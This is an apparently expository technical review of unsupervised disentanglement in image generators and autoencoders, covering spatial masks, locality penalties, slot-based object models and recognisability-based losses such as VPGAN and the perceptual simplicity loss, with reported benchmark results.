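Zhu and colleagues also use colour to show that sometimes neither bias favours one description over another. In the RGB system, three numbers between 0 and 1 give the amounts of red, green and blue. The HSV system describes the same colours by hue (the position on a colour wheel), saturation (how far the colour is from grey) and value (roughly, brightness).

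RGB and HSV each make some color changes look simple and others complicated. Going from pure red, (1, 0, 0) in RGB, to pink, (1, 0.5, 0.5), changes two of the RGB numbers but only the saturation in HSV. Going from a dull red, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), to a yellowish green, (0.5, 1, 0.25), changes only one RGB number but all three in HSV.

Independence doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the amounts of red, green and blue are independent and uniform. Surprisingly, hue, saturation and value are then independent as well:

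- The value is the largest of the three amounts. Whatever it is, the other two amounts are uniform between zero and the value, so their ratios to it follow the same distribution each time. Hue and saturation depend only on these ratios and on which colour is which, so they are independent of the value.
- The saturation is 1 minus the ratio of the smallest amount to the largest. Once these two are fixed, the middle amount is uniform between them, which makes every hue equally likely. So hue is independent of saturation.

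Locality doesn't help choose between RGB and HSV either, and "more green" and "more saturated" are both basic changes. The better choice may depend on the use, since a painter may want HSV and a display engineer may want RGB. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an unsupervised model can't determine which is preferable without outside information. Particular datasets can favor one system, however. If the walls in a set of images differed only in hue, one HSV dimension would describe them all, while RGB would need three.

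### Concepts as short descriptions

One way to define simplicity precisely is by description length. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of data x is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program that outputs them is much shorter than the digits.

Hu uses this measure to define concepts without labels. Let I be a record of everything an agent has experienced, and split it into two parts, P₁ and P₂. Any one of the three must be recoverable from the other two, so the split loses nothing. The cost of the split is its excess information:

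K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I).

Excess information is high if the parts repeat each other or contain material that was not in the original. A natural division into concepts has little of it, which fits the idea that good concepts compress experience.

Description length differs from perceptual simplicity. A very short program can compute whether an image has an even number of red pixels, but nobody can see this by looking. Estimating a person's age from a photograph takes a far longer program, yet people do it without effort. One could bring the two measures closer by defining description length for an observer who already has human vision. In Hu's notation this would be a conditional complexity K(x | y), the length of the shortest program for x given y as input. Here y would be a description of the human visual system, which nobody can write down.

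Without such a y, excess information doesn't solve the problem of scrambled factors. Suppose 1,000 rooms have random wall and floor colours, numbered from 0 to 9. Each random digit takes about 3.322 bits, so the list of wall colours takes about 3,322 bits, and so does the list of floor colours. Together they take 6,644 bits, as much as the full record, so the excess is about zero. Scrambling each room's two numbers as before, into the last digits of a + b and a + 2b, also gives two lists of 1,000 random digits, so the excess is again about zero. The only difference is the few bits needed to describe the scrambling, which don't increase with the number of rooms.

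Hu acknowledges an even simpler case, in which one part contains everything and the other is empty. He answers that concepts must come with compression methods that work with limited computing power. Such methods are necessary anyway, because no program can compute K exactly for all data. The choice of method then determines the concepts, so the inductive bias now comes from the compression method. For example, if a method describes each cluster of data points as a round bell curve of the same width, each point goes to the cluster with the nearest centre, as in k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A different method can give different clusters.

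The framework is more informative about regions. Suppose a boundary B divides an image into two parts. If each part reveals the boundary, the image and the boundary together determine both parts, and the two parts cover the whole image, Hu shows that the excess information equals

K(B) + I(P₁; P₂ | B) + K(B | I),

up to small terms. The first term is the length of the boundary's own description, so a ragged outline costs more than a smooth one. The second is the information that the two sides share once the boundary is known, and the third is the part of the boundary that the image doesn't determine. By this measure, the patch covering half the nose and some of the cheek is a poor choice, because the skin on either side of the cut is much the same. This gives a reason to prefer compact regions that follow the edges of objects, which is more than a preference for small regions provides. It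 doesn't separate a smile from lipstick, since both are on the same side of the boundary.

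## How can a generator confine each factor to part of the image?

Every latent dimension in a generator can usually affect every pixel. Zhu and colleagues restrict this with a Spatial Constriction (SC) module, which gives each dimension a soft mask made of rectangles. The dimension can change the image only where its mask is open.

The generator makes these edits before it produces an image. For CelebA, it starts from a constant grid of 4 × 4 cells with 512 numbers per cell. It doubles the grid's width and height five times, to 128 × 128 cells, and then converts the numbers to colours. The intermediate grids are called feature maps, and a channel is the set of values that one of the 512 numbers takes across all cells. An SC module follows each doubling. The listed layers imply that each of the five modules handles five of the 25 latent dimensions, so some dimensions act on a coarse grid and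 others on a fine one.

### Building the mask

Suppose the feature map has only four rows. To decide which rows a dimension may edit, the module takes these steps:

1. Average each channel over the whole map, which leaves one number per channel.
2. Use two learned functions to turn these averages into two lists, each with one number per row.
3. Apply a softmax to each list, which makes its numbers positive and their sum 1, and then take running totals. Zhu and colleagues borrow this combination, called cumax, from work on language models.
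4. In each row, multiply the first running total by one minus the second.

If the first softmax gives (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), its running totals are (0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0), and the jump at row 2 opens the gate. If the second softmax gives (0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.8), its running totals are (0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 1.0), and the jump at row 4 closes the gate.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
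| First running total | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| One minus the second | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gate (their product) | 0.095 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |

The gate is a soft version of the interval (0, 1, 1, 0). Small changes to the two lists move its ends gradually, which gives training a gradient that a hard interval would not provide.

The module builds a gate for the columns in the same way, using two more functions. It then multiplies every row value by every column value (the outer product), which produces a mask shaped like a soft rectangle. If the column gate has the same four values as the row gate, the mask is 0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 0.52 in the four cells where rows 2 and 3 cross columns 2 and 3, and at most 0.07 everywhere else. Zhu and colleagues chose a shape with so few adjustable parts because they wanted simple, compact regions.

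Some factors need more than one rectangle, so the module builds J of them and averages them into a mask Π. With six rectangles, a cell inside only one of them has a mask value of at most 1/6. A dimension can therefore edit a region strongly only where several rectangles overlap.

The last step is the edit itself, which uses adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), a technique from style transfer. AdaIN rescales each channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the map, multiplies it by one number and adds another. Here the latent dimension determines both numbers. The module then blends the result with the original features:

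output = (1 − Π) × original + Π × edited.

If a feature is 2 and AdaIN would change it to 5, a mask value of 0.52 gives 0.48 × 2 + 0.52 × 5 = 3.56. Where the mask is 0, the feature stays at 2 whatever the value of the latent dimension.

### Gaps in the restriction

The module limits the shapes a region can take, but the mask can still be large. The training loss combines the GAN objective with the loss for perceptual simplicity, and neither penalizes the mask's size. The mask for a head-pose dimension can therefore cover most of the face.

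The mask can also vary between images, because the module computes it from the features. In the CelebA generator, the first module's input features come only from the constant grid, so a mask computed directly from them is the same for every image. Later modules receive features that earlier dimensions have changed. If an earlier dimension makes the hair longer, the channel averages change, which can shift the region that a later dimension edits. But averaging over the whole map discards most information about position, so the mask may vary between images without being able to follow an object that moves.

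The mask restricts where an edit to a factor changes the feature map, but the edit can still spread to pixels outside the mask. In the CelebA generator, more convolutions follow every SC module, and each one computes a cell's new value from that cell and its neighbours. One cell of the 8 × 8 map corresponds to 16 × 16 pixels of the finished image, so a single convolution at this stage, with the usual 3 × 3 filter, spreads the edit up to 16 pixels beyond the mask. Later convolutions spread it further.

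As written, the formula also prevents any dimension from directly editing the bottom or right edge of a feature map. A running total of numbers that sum to 1 always ends at 1, so the gate is 0 in the last row and the last column. Convolutions can still carry changes into these edges, which take up an eighth of the height and an eighth of the width on the 8 × 8 map.

### Testing the mask on CelebA

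Zhu and colleagues varied the number of rectangles and compared their rectangles with a more common kind of mask, which applies a softmax over all positions. Besides FID, they report Perceptual Path Length (PPL) and Traversal Perceptual Length (TPL), which adds up the perceptual change along the latent axes. Lower is better for all three.

| Mask | TPL | PPL | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over positions | 14.8 | 49.3 | 18.4 |
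| 1 rectangle | 5.4 | 29.2 | 9.0 |
| 3 rectangles | 7.0 | 35.8 | 7.7 |
| 4 rectangles | 7.1 | 38.4 | 5.9 |
| 6 rectangles | 8.1 | 38.9 | 6.0 |
| 9 rectangles | 8.2 | 40.0 | 6.2 |

The softmax mask was worse on every measure. On FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs from Flickr, the difference in image quality was even larger, with an FID of 57.1 against 13.5. This is probably because the values in a softmax mask must sum to 1. On a 16 × 16 map, the mask can edit one cell at full strength or all 256 cells at a strength of 0.004, but it can't edit a whole region strongly. Zhu and colleagues note that softmax is better suited to averaging features than to modifying them. Most of the softmax masks looked like scattered points, although those for smile and fringe made some sense.

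The two masks differ in total strength as well as in shape, so this comparison doesn't show that rectangles are the best shape. A fairer comparison would use a free-form mask that could reach 1 in every cell.

A single rectangle gave the best TPL but the worst FID among the rectangular masks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that each dimension can make only very simple changes with too few rectangles and starts to mix factors with too many, so they recommend three to six. Their main CelebA results match those for six rectangles, even though four did slightly better on all three measures. They report one value per setting and no variation between runs, so small differences like this one may be due to chance.

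The low TPL for one rectangle is also ambiguous, because TPL falls when the images change less along the latent axes, and a dimension confined to one rectangle may have less effect on the image. Zhu and colleagues warn that the measure tends to favour generators that produce blurry images.

### One code for each cell of a grid

A designer can fix in advance where each dimension acts, instead of having the model learn it. In many GANs, one large matrix turns the noise vector into the first feature map, so every noise number can influence every cell. *Disentangled Image Generation Through Structured Noise Injection* (Alharbi and Wonka, 2020) splits the vector into pieces and gives each cell its own piece and its own small matrix. For a 4 × 4 map with 512 channels and 128 noise numbers, the full matrix has 8,192 × 128 = 1,048,576 weights. Using 16 separate matrices, each turning 8 numbers into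 512, keeps 65,536 of those weights and fixes the rest at zero.

Pose and gender affect the whole face, so a network with purely local codes had to store them in many codes at once, and changing a cell near the mouth or jaw sometimes changed the person's pose or gender. Alharbi and Wonka therefore added one number that all cells share. On FFHQ, the network learned without labels to use this number for pose. Changing the mouth could still alter the size of the jaw, which made the person look younger or older, so they added four more numbers, one for each quarter of the map. The final map has 8 × 8 cells with 16 local numbers each, so the complete code has 64 × 16 + 4 + 1 = 1,029 numbers. A separate style code controls colours and the general look of the background.

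The main comparison is with StyleGAN, a widely used face generator, on FFHQ images of 256 × 256 pixels. Path length measured from the noise input fell from 280.6 to 93.1, which indicates smoother changes. FID rose from 10.7 to 12.1, so the images were slightly worse. Alharbi and Wonka consider some loss of quality unavoidable, because neighbouring cells no longer share a common source and later layers have to make them consistent.

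These scores don't measure whether changes stay within the intended part of the image. The evidence that they do comes from example images, in which giving different faces the same mouth codes produces the same degree of smile. Alharbi and Wonka also expect small changes in the surrounding area, because the later layers overlap. Nothing in the method makes any single number in a local code correspond to a concept such as "smile", which in their example depends on 64 numbers, 16 in each of four cells.

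### Separating position from appearance

A grid of codes suits aligned faces, where the mouth is always in about the same place. In dSprites, the heart can be anywhere, so a fixed region can't describe it. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (Watters, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) addresses this kind of data with a different VAE decoder.

An ordinary decoder starts with a small feature map and enlarges it step by step. It applies the same filters everywhere and gives them no direct information about position, which makes it hard to draw an object in a given place. Watters and colleagues instead copy the whole latent code to every pixel of a 64 × 64 grid and append the pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates to each copy. With ten latent dimensions, each pixel starts with 12 numbers. They then apply convolutions without enlarging the grid.

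The network can now draw an object in the right place with little more than a comparison. If one latent dimension holds 0.3 for horizontal position, the network can colour the pixels whose horizontal coordinate is close to 0.3. A dimension for hue can change the colour of those pixels wherever they are. The design makes it easy for the network to keep position and appearance in separate dimensions, though it doesn't confine any dimension to a region.

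On a coloured version of dSprites, a standard VAE had a MIG of 0.147 with this decoder and 0.052 with the ordinary one. When Watters and colleagues shuffled the coordinates, so that each pixel still had a unique pair but neighbouring pixels no longer had similar ones, MIG fell to 0.104. The orderly layout of the coordinates therefore explains only part of the improvement. The absence of enlarging layers seems to explain some of the rest, because MIG fell from 0.147 to 0.110 when they put three such layers back. This decoder's advantage was much less clear on the FactorVAE score, at 0.208 against 0.174, with standard deviations of 0.084 and 0.043.

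The broadcast decoder helped most with small objects. Training encourages a VAE to give nearby positions similar codes because an object overlaps with a slightly shifted copy of itself. This overlap is smaller for small objects. With circles 10% as wide as the image, the ordinary decoder learned a tangled and discontinuous code, while the broadcast decoder separated the factors even when the circles were only 7.5% as wide.

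The benefit is smaller when position doesn't vary. It was unclear for circles that differed only in redness and greenness. The factors looked well separated on the 3D Shapes images, but Watters and colleagues attribute any improvement there to the simpler network rather than to the coordinates.

Their decoder also doesn't always align its dimensions with horizontal and vertical position. For circles that varied only in position, some runs learned a neat grid with rotated axes, and their MIG was close to zero. Watters and colleagues consider this acceptable because they mainly want position separated from other properties such as colour, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition, under which each dimension has to match a single factor.

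### One mask for each object

Scenes with several objects allow another form of locality. Object-centric models describe a scene with a set of vectors, called slots, ideally one per object. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, review two ways of keeping the slots apart. In early models, the decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, and blends the pictures according to the masks:

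image = m₁ × x₁ + m₂ × x₂ + … + m_K × x_K,

where xₖ is the picture from slot k and the masks m₁ to m_K add up to 1 at each pixel. If one mask is near 1 at a pixel, the others must be near 0, so each slot tends to take over its own region. Models based on slot attention build the competition into the encoder instead, and assign each slot to particular locations in the input image.

Jung and colleagues tested slots by predicting each object's properties from its slot. On CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes with several simple solids, predictions using the original slot attention model were correct 79% of the time for shape, 91% for colour and 93% for material. On CLEVRTex, where the objects and backgrounds have complicated textures, accuracy was only 30% for shape and 8% for material. A newer model that combines slot attention with a stronger decoder raised these figures to 68% and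 52%.

Unlike the rectangles of Zhu and colleagues, these masks can follow an object around the image. But a slot contains all of its object's properties, including colour, shape, material and position, so the masks separate objects but not their properties.

### Making the mask part of the code

*Factorized Diffusion Autoencoder for Unsupervised Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wu and Zheng, 2024) proposes a way to separate some of those properties. Wu and Zheng criticise Zhu and colleagues for leaving the masks out of the latent code. In their model, an encoder turns an image into several pairs of codes. In each pair, the content code is meant to describe what something looks like, and the mask code is meant to describe its position and outline. For 3D Shapes, they use six pairs, with 80 numbers in each code.

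The model turns the mask codes into six masks, multiplies each content code by its mask and adds the results. This gives a map of what should appear at each pixel. A diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise from images, uses the map to reconstruct the original image from a noisy version.

These masks also use a softmax, but across the six masks at each pixel rather than across positions. A mask can therefore cover an area of any size, provided the other masks have low values there. Two additional losses keep the pairs distinct. One reduces correlation between content codes, and the other reduces the entropy of the masks at each pixel, which is the sum of −m log m over the six values. If all six masks have equal values at a pixel, the entropy is log 6 ≈ 1.79. If one has the value 0.95 and the others 0.01 each, it is about 0.28.

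On 3D Shapes, the model achieved a DCI disentanglement score of 0.917, the highest of the 14 methods Wu and Zheng compared, and a FactorVAE score of 98.7%. To calculate DCI, Wu and Zheng first reduced each code to its three main components. The model's MIG of 0.473 was lower than that of some competitors, partly because MIG penalises spreading a factor over several numbers, which a model with long codes naturally does.

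They also removed parts of the model to see which mattered, using MPI3D, a dataset of photographs of a robotic arm. An autoencoder with a single code and no masks had a DCI score of 0.506. Adding the content codes and masks raised it to 0.631, and then adding both losses raised it only to 0.644. Most of the improvement in DCI therefore came from the codes and masks. The losses had more effect on MIG, which rose from 0.152 to 0.197.

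This model puts an object's colour and shape in different codes, which locality alone can't do. When Wu and Zheng swapped codes between images from 3D Shapes, one content code changed the object's colour, and the mask code paired with it changed the object's shape. The floor and the wall each had a content code for their colour. Wu and Zheng don't report independent control of the object's size. Size and shape both alter the mask's outline, so dividing content from outline doesn't by itself separate them.

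Orientation was harder because turning the camera moves the object, wall and floor together. Wu and Zheng had to swap three mask codes at once to change orientation. A person can work out which three by looking at the masks, but the model has no single code for it.

### Penalising widespread changes

A model can also favour local effects without masks. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L₁ Regularization* (Rhodes and Lee, 2021) adds a penalty based on the decoder's Jacobian, a table of how much each pixel changes in response to a small change in each latent dimension. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries, or the L₁ norm.

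Reducing the coloured room to one wall pixel with redness a and one floor pixel with redness b shows why absolute values matter. In the rotated code, a one-unit change in either u or v changes the redness of both pixels by about 0.71.

| Latent dimensions | Entries of the Jacobian | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| u, v | 0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 2.83 | 2 |

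A penalty based on squares is the same for both codes, but the L₁ penalty is lower for the code that uses wall colour and floor colour. Minimising the L₁ penalty therefore selects that code, which requiring independence alone does not do.

This also explains what the penalty adds to an ordinary β-VAE. Rhodes and Lee cite earlier findings that β-VAEs already tend to align their latent dimensions with the directions in which the image changes most. That may be enough to separate the wall and floor factors if the wall is much larger than the floor. If two factors have equally large effects, this tendency doesn't favor any rotation of them over another.

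Rhodes and Lee created such a case with images of three identical black dots that move independently. Each dimension of the β-VAE mixed the movements of several dots. Adding the L₁ penalty separated the movements of individual dots. The penalised model also separated the arms better in images made by tiling four photographs of a robotic arm. On small patches of natural photographs, its dimensions affected compact areas, whereas those of the β-VAE affected the whole patch.

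The improvement also appeared only among similar images. Rhodes and Lee computed MIG on small sets of images in which every dot stayed close to a chosen position, then averaged the results. The penalised model scored significantly higher than the β-VAE when the dots could vary by 1% of their range, but the two were statistically indistinguishable when the dots could vary across the full range. The Jacobian describes only small changes around one image, so a dimension can move one dot in some images and a different dot in others.

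The dataset makes this result look somewhat worse than it is. Because the dots are identical, swapping two of them leaves the image unchanged. No encoder can identify which one the program drew as "dot 1", so even an ideal model couldn't get a perfect score across the whole dataset. But even if the dots had different colours, the penalty wouldn't require a dimension to follow the same dot everywhere.

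The L₁ penalty measures how much the pixels change, regardless of whether they are next to each other. Changing a hundred pixels scattered over the image incurs the same penalty as changing a hundred in one patch by the same amount, so the compact regions in the experiments must partly come from the images or the convolutional decoder. A rectangular mask prevents scattered changes but, unlike the L₁ penalty, doesn't let the changed region follow a moving dot.

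The penalty also slows training, which took about two and a half hours instead of 45 minutes. To estimate the Jacobian, Rhodes and Lee slightly change each of ten latent dimensions in turn and generate a new image each time. When the penalty was too strong, the model collapsed, since a decoder can also reduce the penalty by ignoring its latent code. Rhodes and Lee don't expect the method to help with images of a single robot, where the main factors all affect the same object in the same place.

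### Factors that affect the whole image

Jung and colleagues argue that spatial exclusivity suits objects, which usually occupy different pixels, but not global attributes. An artistic style affects every pixel, so a model that assigns each pixel to one slot has no natural way to represent it. They also object to having to redesign the network or the loss whenever a dataset contains a new kind of factor.

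Their alternative puts the assumption into a rule for mixing images. Training includes these steps:

1. Encode two images, each as K latent vectors.
2. Combine some vectors from the first image with some from the second, following the mixing rule.
3. Decode the combination into a new image.
4. Adjust the encoder so that the new image is more realistic, as measured by a separate diffusion model trained on the same dataset, and so that encoding it again returns the combined vectors.

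For attributes, the rule takes each numbered vector from exactly one of the two images. A face should have one nose, so if vector 3 describes the nose, the new image needs exactly one vector 3. For objects, the rule picks any K of the 2K vectors, since a scene can contain a cube from each image. If a dataset has both kinds of factor, the first few vectors follow the attribute rule and the rest follow the object rule.

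To test the combination, Jung and colleagues rendered CLEVR scenes in four artistic styles, swapped the style vector between two images, and checked whether a classifier recognised the new style. Their model succeeded 96.5% of the time, while two slot-based models scored 9.5% and 12.2%. Those two scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because an image that keeps its old style counts as wrong. The slot-based models still described objects well, and one predicted colour correctly for 95% of objects, compared with 90% for the new method. These results support the claim that slots handle objects well but global style badly.

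The choice of rule made a large difference. With the object rule, the DCI score on 3D Shapes fell from 0.887 to 0.127. With the attribute rule, the accuracy for object shape on CLEVR fell from 87% to 65%.

Jung and colleagues' comparison with an additive decoder is less convincing. This decoder draws a separate picture for each latent vector and adds the pictures together. It had a DCI score of 0.031 on 3D Shapes, which they attribute to a violation of spatial exclusivity, since several attributes can affect the same part of the image. But without slot attention, the same decoder also failed on the objects in CLEVR, where spatial exclusivity should hold, and allowed colour to be predicted correctly only 15% of the time. Its failure on 3D Shapes may therefore have had other causes.

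Mixing also doesn't remove the original ambiguity. In the coloured room, u and v are independent, so taking u from one room and v from another always produces a realistic image of an ordinary room, and a suitable encoder can recover u and v from it. The blended code therefore satisfies the attribute rule, just as wall colour and floor colour do. The method's good results on 3D Shapes must depend partly on something else, such as the network architecture, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee.

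They also assume that the user knows in advance which kinds of factor the data contain. For the CLEVR scenes with artistic styles, they set aside the first vector for style before training. They suggest that future methods might learn the mixing rule from the dataset.

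## How can training reward simple variations?

Spatial locality can't separate a smile from lipstick, because both change the mouth. A preference for simple changes might separate them, but nobody has a formula for how simple a change looks to a person. Researchers therefore use substitutes that a computer can calculate. A common one is how easily a neural network recognises the change.

### Guessing which dimension changed

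Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*, start from how people read latent traversals. Suppose someone sees several pairs of faces, with the two faces in each pair differing in the same latent dimension. If the code is disentangled, a few pairs are enough to see that the dimension controls, for example, the fringe, whereas pairs from an entangled code have no obvious pattern. Zhu and colleagues define variation predictability as how easy it is to predict the changed dimension from a pair of images, where "easy" means that learning to predict it takes few training examples.

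Their model, VPGAN, turns this into a guessing game:

1. Choose a latent dimension d at random.
2. Draw a latent code, then draw a second value for dimension d. This gives two codes that differ only in d.
3. Generate an image from each code, x₁ and x₂, and show both to a recogniser Q.
4. Q gives each dimension a probability of being the one that changed. Adjust Q and the generator so that the probability of the right answer rises.

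The discriminator still compares generated images with real ones. If V(G, D) is the usual GAN objective, the full objective is

min over G, max over D: V(G, D) − α I(x₁, x₂; d),

where α sets the importance of the game and I(x₁, x₂; d) is the mutual information between the image pair and the changed dimension. As in InfoGAN, the recogniser provides a lower bound. If H(d) is the uncertainty about d before seeing the images and q is the probability that Q gives, then

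I(x₁, x₂; d) ≥ H(d) + E[log q(d | x₁, x₂)].

The two sides differ by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and Q's, which is never negative. VPGAN's face model has 30 latent dimensions, so H(d) = log 30 ≈ 3.40. If Q gives every dimension a probability of 1/30, the bound is 0. If Q always gives the right dimension a probability of 1/2, the bound is 3.40 − 0.69 = 2.71. If Q always gives the right dimension a probability of 1, the bound is 3.40.

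Zhu, in *Variation Predictability for Disentanglement*, the supplement to the paper, shows that InfoGAN already rewards something similar. For two independent codes z₁ and z₂ with difference Δz,

I(x₁; z₁) + I(x₂; z₂) = I(x₁, x₂; Δz) + I(x₁, x₂; z₁ | Δz).

InfoGAN maximises the left side. The right side splits this quantity into information about how the codes differ and information about where the first code lies, given that difference. VPGAN replaces this objective with the smaller task of predicting which one dimension changed. Zhu suggests that this easier task may explain why VPGAN trained more stably than InfoGAN, which sometimes produced only black images.

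### Possible is not the same as easy

The definition of predictability concerns how many examples a network needs, but mutual information measures only whether the images reveal the answer. In the coloured room, anyone can tell the blended latents u and v apart, because u shifts both colours in the same direction and v shifts them in opposite directions. The mutual information therefore reaches its maximum of log 2 ≈ 0.69, just as it does for wall colour and floor colour. More generally, if the code can be recovered from any image, a perfect recogniser can recover both codes in a pair and identify which number differs. The objective then does not favour concepts over their blends.

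An experiment in the supplement shows how much the number of examples affects accuracy. Zhu trained classifiers to identify which dimension had changed, both for a β-VAE and for CascadeVAE, a better disentangled model. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on new pairs.

| Share of pairs used for training | dSprites: β-VAE | dSprites: CascadeVAE | 3D Shapes: β-VAE | 3D Shapes: CascadeVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
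| 1% | 42.2% | 62.4% | 39.7% | 70.6% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 97.1% |
| 90% | 97.1% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 99.4% |

With few examples, the classifier did much better on the disentangled model, but with many examples the difference almost disappeared. Zhu and colleagues therefore use few examples in the VP metric, their evaluation score based on predictability. In training, however, VPGAN's recogniser receives new pairs at every step, which is more like the many-example case in the bottom row. If VPGAN does favour disentangled codes, it is probably because changes that the recogniser learns quickly earn the generator a reward early in training, and the generator may then settle on them.

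About a third of the dimensions in VPGAN's face models had no effect, or an effect too subtle to see. Zhu and colleagues welcome this because it means the model doesn't fill spare dimensions with entangled information. But the training objective should discourage inactive dimensions. If 10 of the 30 dimensions did nothing, Q could only guess among those ten, and the bound could not exceed 3.40 − (log 10)/3 ≈ 2.63. So either training stopped short of the maximum, or some dimensions made changes that Q could detect but people couldn't.

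In VPGAN, then, a "simple" change is one that a network can tell apart from the changes made by other dimensions.

### The perceptual simplicity loss

In *Where and What?*, Zhu and colleagues give the recogniser Q the harder task of estimating the whole code. They draw a latent code c and generate an image from it. They then add a random amount to one dimension k to get a second code c′, and generate a second image. Q estimates the two codes as ĉ and ĉ′.

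On dimension k, the loss is the ordinary squared error for both estimates:

(ĉₖ − cₖ)² + (ĉ′ₖ − c′ₖ)².

The two codes have the same value cᵢ on every other dimension i. Here the loss counts only the error of the average estimate:

2 × ((ĉᵢ + ĉ′ᵢ)/2 − cᵢ)².

The perceptual simplicity (PS) loss is the average of these terms over all dimensions. Zhu and colleagues multiply it by a weight λ, which is 0.01 for faces, and add it to the GAN loss.

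To see what the averaging does, let e and e′ be the errors of the two estimates on a shared dimension. The ordinary cost would be e² + e′². The PS loss has (e + e′)²/2 instead, and expanding the squares shows that

(e + e′)²/2 = e² + e′² − (e − e′)²/2.

Both estimates have the same target, so e − e′ is the difference between them, ĉᵢ − ĉ′ᵢ. Before averaging over the dimensions, the PS loss is therefore ordinary reconstruction error minus half the squared difference on each shared dimension.

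| Errors of the two estimates | Ordinary cost | Cost on a shared dimension |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 and −0.3 | 0.18 | 0 |
| +0.3 and 0 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| +0.3 and +0.3 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The size of the perturbation is less clear. The paper defines the new value as c′ₖ = cₖ + p and draws p from a normal distribution with mean cₖ and variance p_var. Taken literally, this formula doubles the value on average. A face with a pose value of 1.5 would move to about 3, while a face with a value of 0 would stay at 0 on average. It seems more likely that the distribution describes c′ₖ rather than p, which would give p a mean of 0. If cₖ follows a standard normal distribution and p_var is 1, as for faces, the new values have a variance of 5 under the literal reading and 2 under the other.

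The instructions for the released code, zhuxinqimac's *PS-SC GAN*, include an example command for CelebA that sets epsilon_loss to 3 and turns on random_eps, but they don't explain how either option relates to p_var. The size of the perturbation could affect training, since large perturbations are easier to recognise but produce codes that the generator otherwise seldom receives.

For dSprites and 3D Shapes, Zhu and colleagues reduce p_var to 0.2. They also perturb the dimensions in turn, moving to the next one every thousand images, because this made training more stable than choosing k at random.

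### Does this loss produce simple variations?

Zhu and colleagues argue that their training method rewards simple variations because it penalises mistakes on the perturbed dimension more than mistakes on other dimensions. The generator can reduce this penalty by making the effect of the perturbed dimension easier to recognise. Every dimension is perturbed at some point during training, so they should all come to control simple changes.

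The premise is usually correct. If the errors on the two images are unrelated and equally large on average, a shared dimension adds half as much to the loss as dimension k does. With 25 dimensions, k then accounts for 1/13 of the loss, or 7.7%, compared with 4% under ordinary reconstruction. But over many steps each dimension is perturbed equally often, so this extra weight evens out across dimensions.

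The lasting difference is that ordinary reconstruction penalises disagreement on the shared dimensions in full, while the PS loss subtracts part of the penalty. This seems counterproductive, because the disagreement measures how much Q's estimate of one dimension moves when a different one changes. If turning the head changes Q's estimate of the smile, the two dimensions interfere with each other.

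Like ordinary reconstruction loss, the PS loss reaches its minimum of zero when Q recovers every code exactly. In the coloured room, Q can calculate u and v from the two colours, so the blended code also reaches zero loss. As with VPGAN, any preference for wall colour and floor colour over u and v must come from the recogniser's limits or from the course of training.

Zhu and colleagues compare their loss to earlier VAE losses, which also treat shared dimensions differently from unshared ones but use pairs of images that differ in a known attribute. Those pairs contain information about human concepts because a person decided what should vary. With the PS loss, the model generates both images itself, so a pair that differs in u is just as acceptable as one that differs in wall colour.

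Adding the loss to InfoGAN, without the masks, lowered the Traversal Perceptual Length from 10.9 to 8.5 on CelebA and from 33.4 to 30.7 on FFHQ. FID rose slightly on CelebA, from 6.0 to 6.2, and more on FFHQ, from 11.0 to 13.8. Each number is a single reported value, and a lower Traversal Perceptual Length can also mean that the images change less. In the full model with masks, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 worsened the Traversal Perceptual Length on CelebA from 8.1 to 9.1. If the loss measured simplicity directly, raising λ should have lowered it, but the stronger loss also damaged image quality, which may have affected the result.

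What a network recognises easily will match what people find simple only under certain conditions:

- The network must learn changes in roughly the order of difficulty that people experience. Ageing, for example, should be easy for it, and a faint pattern of pixels should be hard.
- The generator must not be able to help the recogniser with signals that people miss. Because the two networks train together, they can develop such signals, and the discriminator prevents only those that make images look unrealistic to it.
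- Blends of concepts must be harder to learn than the concepts themselves.

The last condition may hold in the coloured room, because a network can recognise a change in wall colour from the wall alone but has to compare the wall with the floor to tell u from v. This argument doesn't apply to a smile and lipstick, which share a region. Neither paper tests whether the same changes are easy for people and recognisers.

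### Searching a finished generator

Another way to prevent private signals is to keep the generator's weights fixed. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (Voynov and Babenko, 2020) does this with a trained GAN and looks for directions in its latent space that produce recognisable changes. A direction can combine many latent dimensions, so the search may find a concept even if no single dimension matches it.

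The directions are the columns of a matrix A. At each step, Voynov and Babenko draw a code, choose direction k and shift the code along it by a random amount ε between −6 and 6. If the shift is smaller than 0.5 in either direction, they enlarge it to 0.5, because tiny shifts hardly change the image. A network called the reconstructor sees the images before and after the shift and estimates k and ε. Training adjusts the directions and the reconstructor to minimise

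classification error for k + 0.25 × absolute error for ε,

where the classification error is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reconstructor gives to the right direction.

When Voynov and Babenko allowed directions of any length in this search, some became extremely long. Shifting that far gave nearly the same image whatever the starting code, so the reconstructor could easily identify the direction even though the change was useless. They therefore fixed the length of each direction at 1 and, in some experiments, also made the directions perpendicular. Having the reconstructor estimate ε also helps, because it can't infer the size of the shift from an image that is always the same.

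With these restrictions, the method found directions for changes such as zooming and recolouring. In BigGAN, which generates photographs of many kinds of object, it found a direction that removes the background. Voynov and Babenko used this direction to create training data for a model that finds the main object in a picture, and the model was competitive with other methods that need little supervision. A search based on labels would probably have missed this direction, because it can find only what people have labelled.

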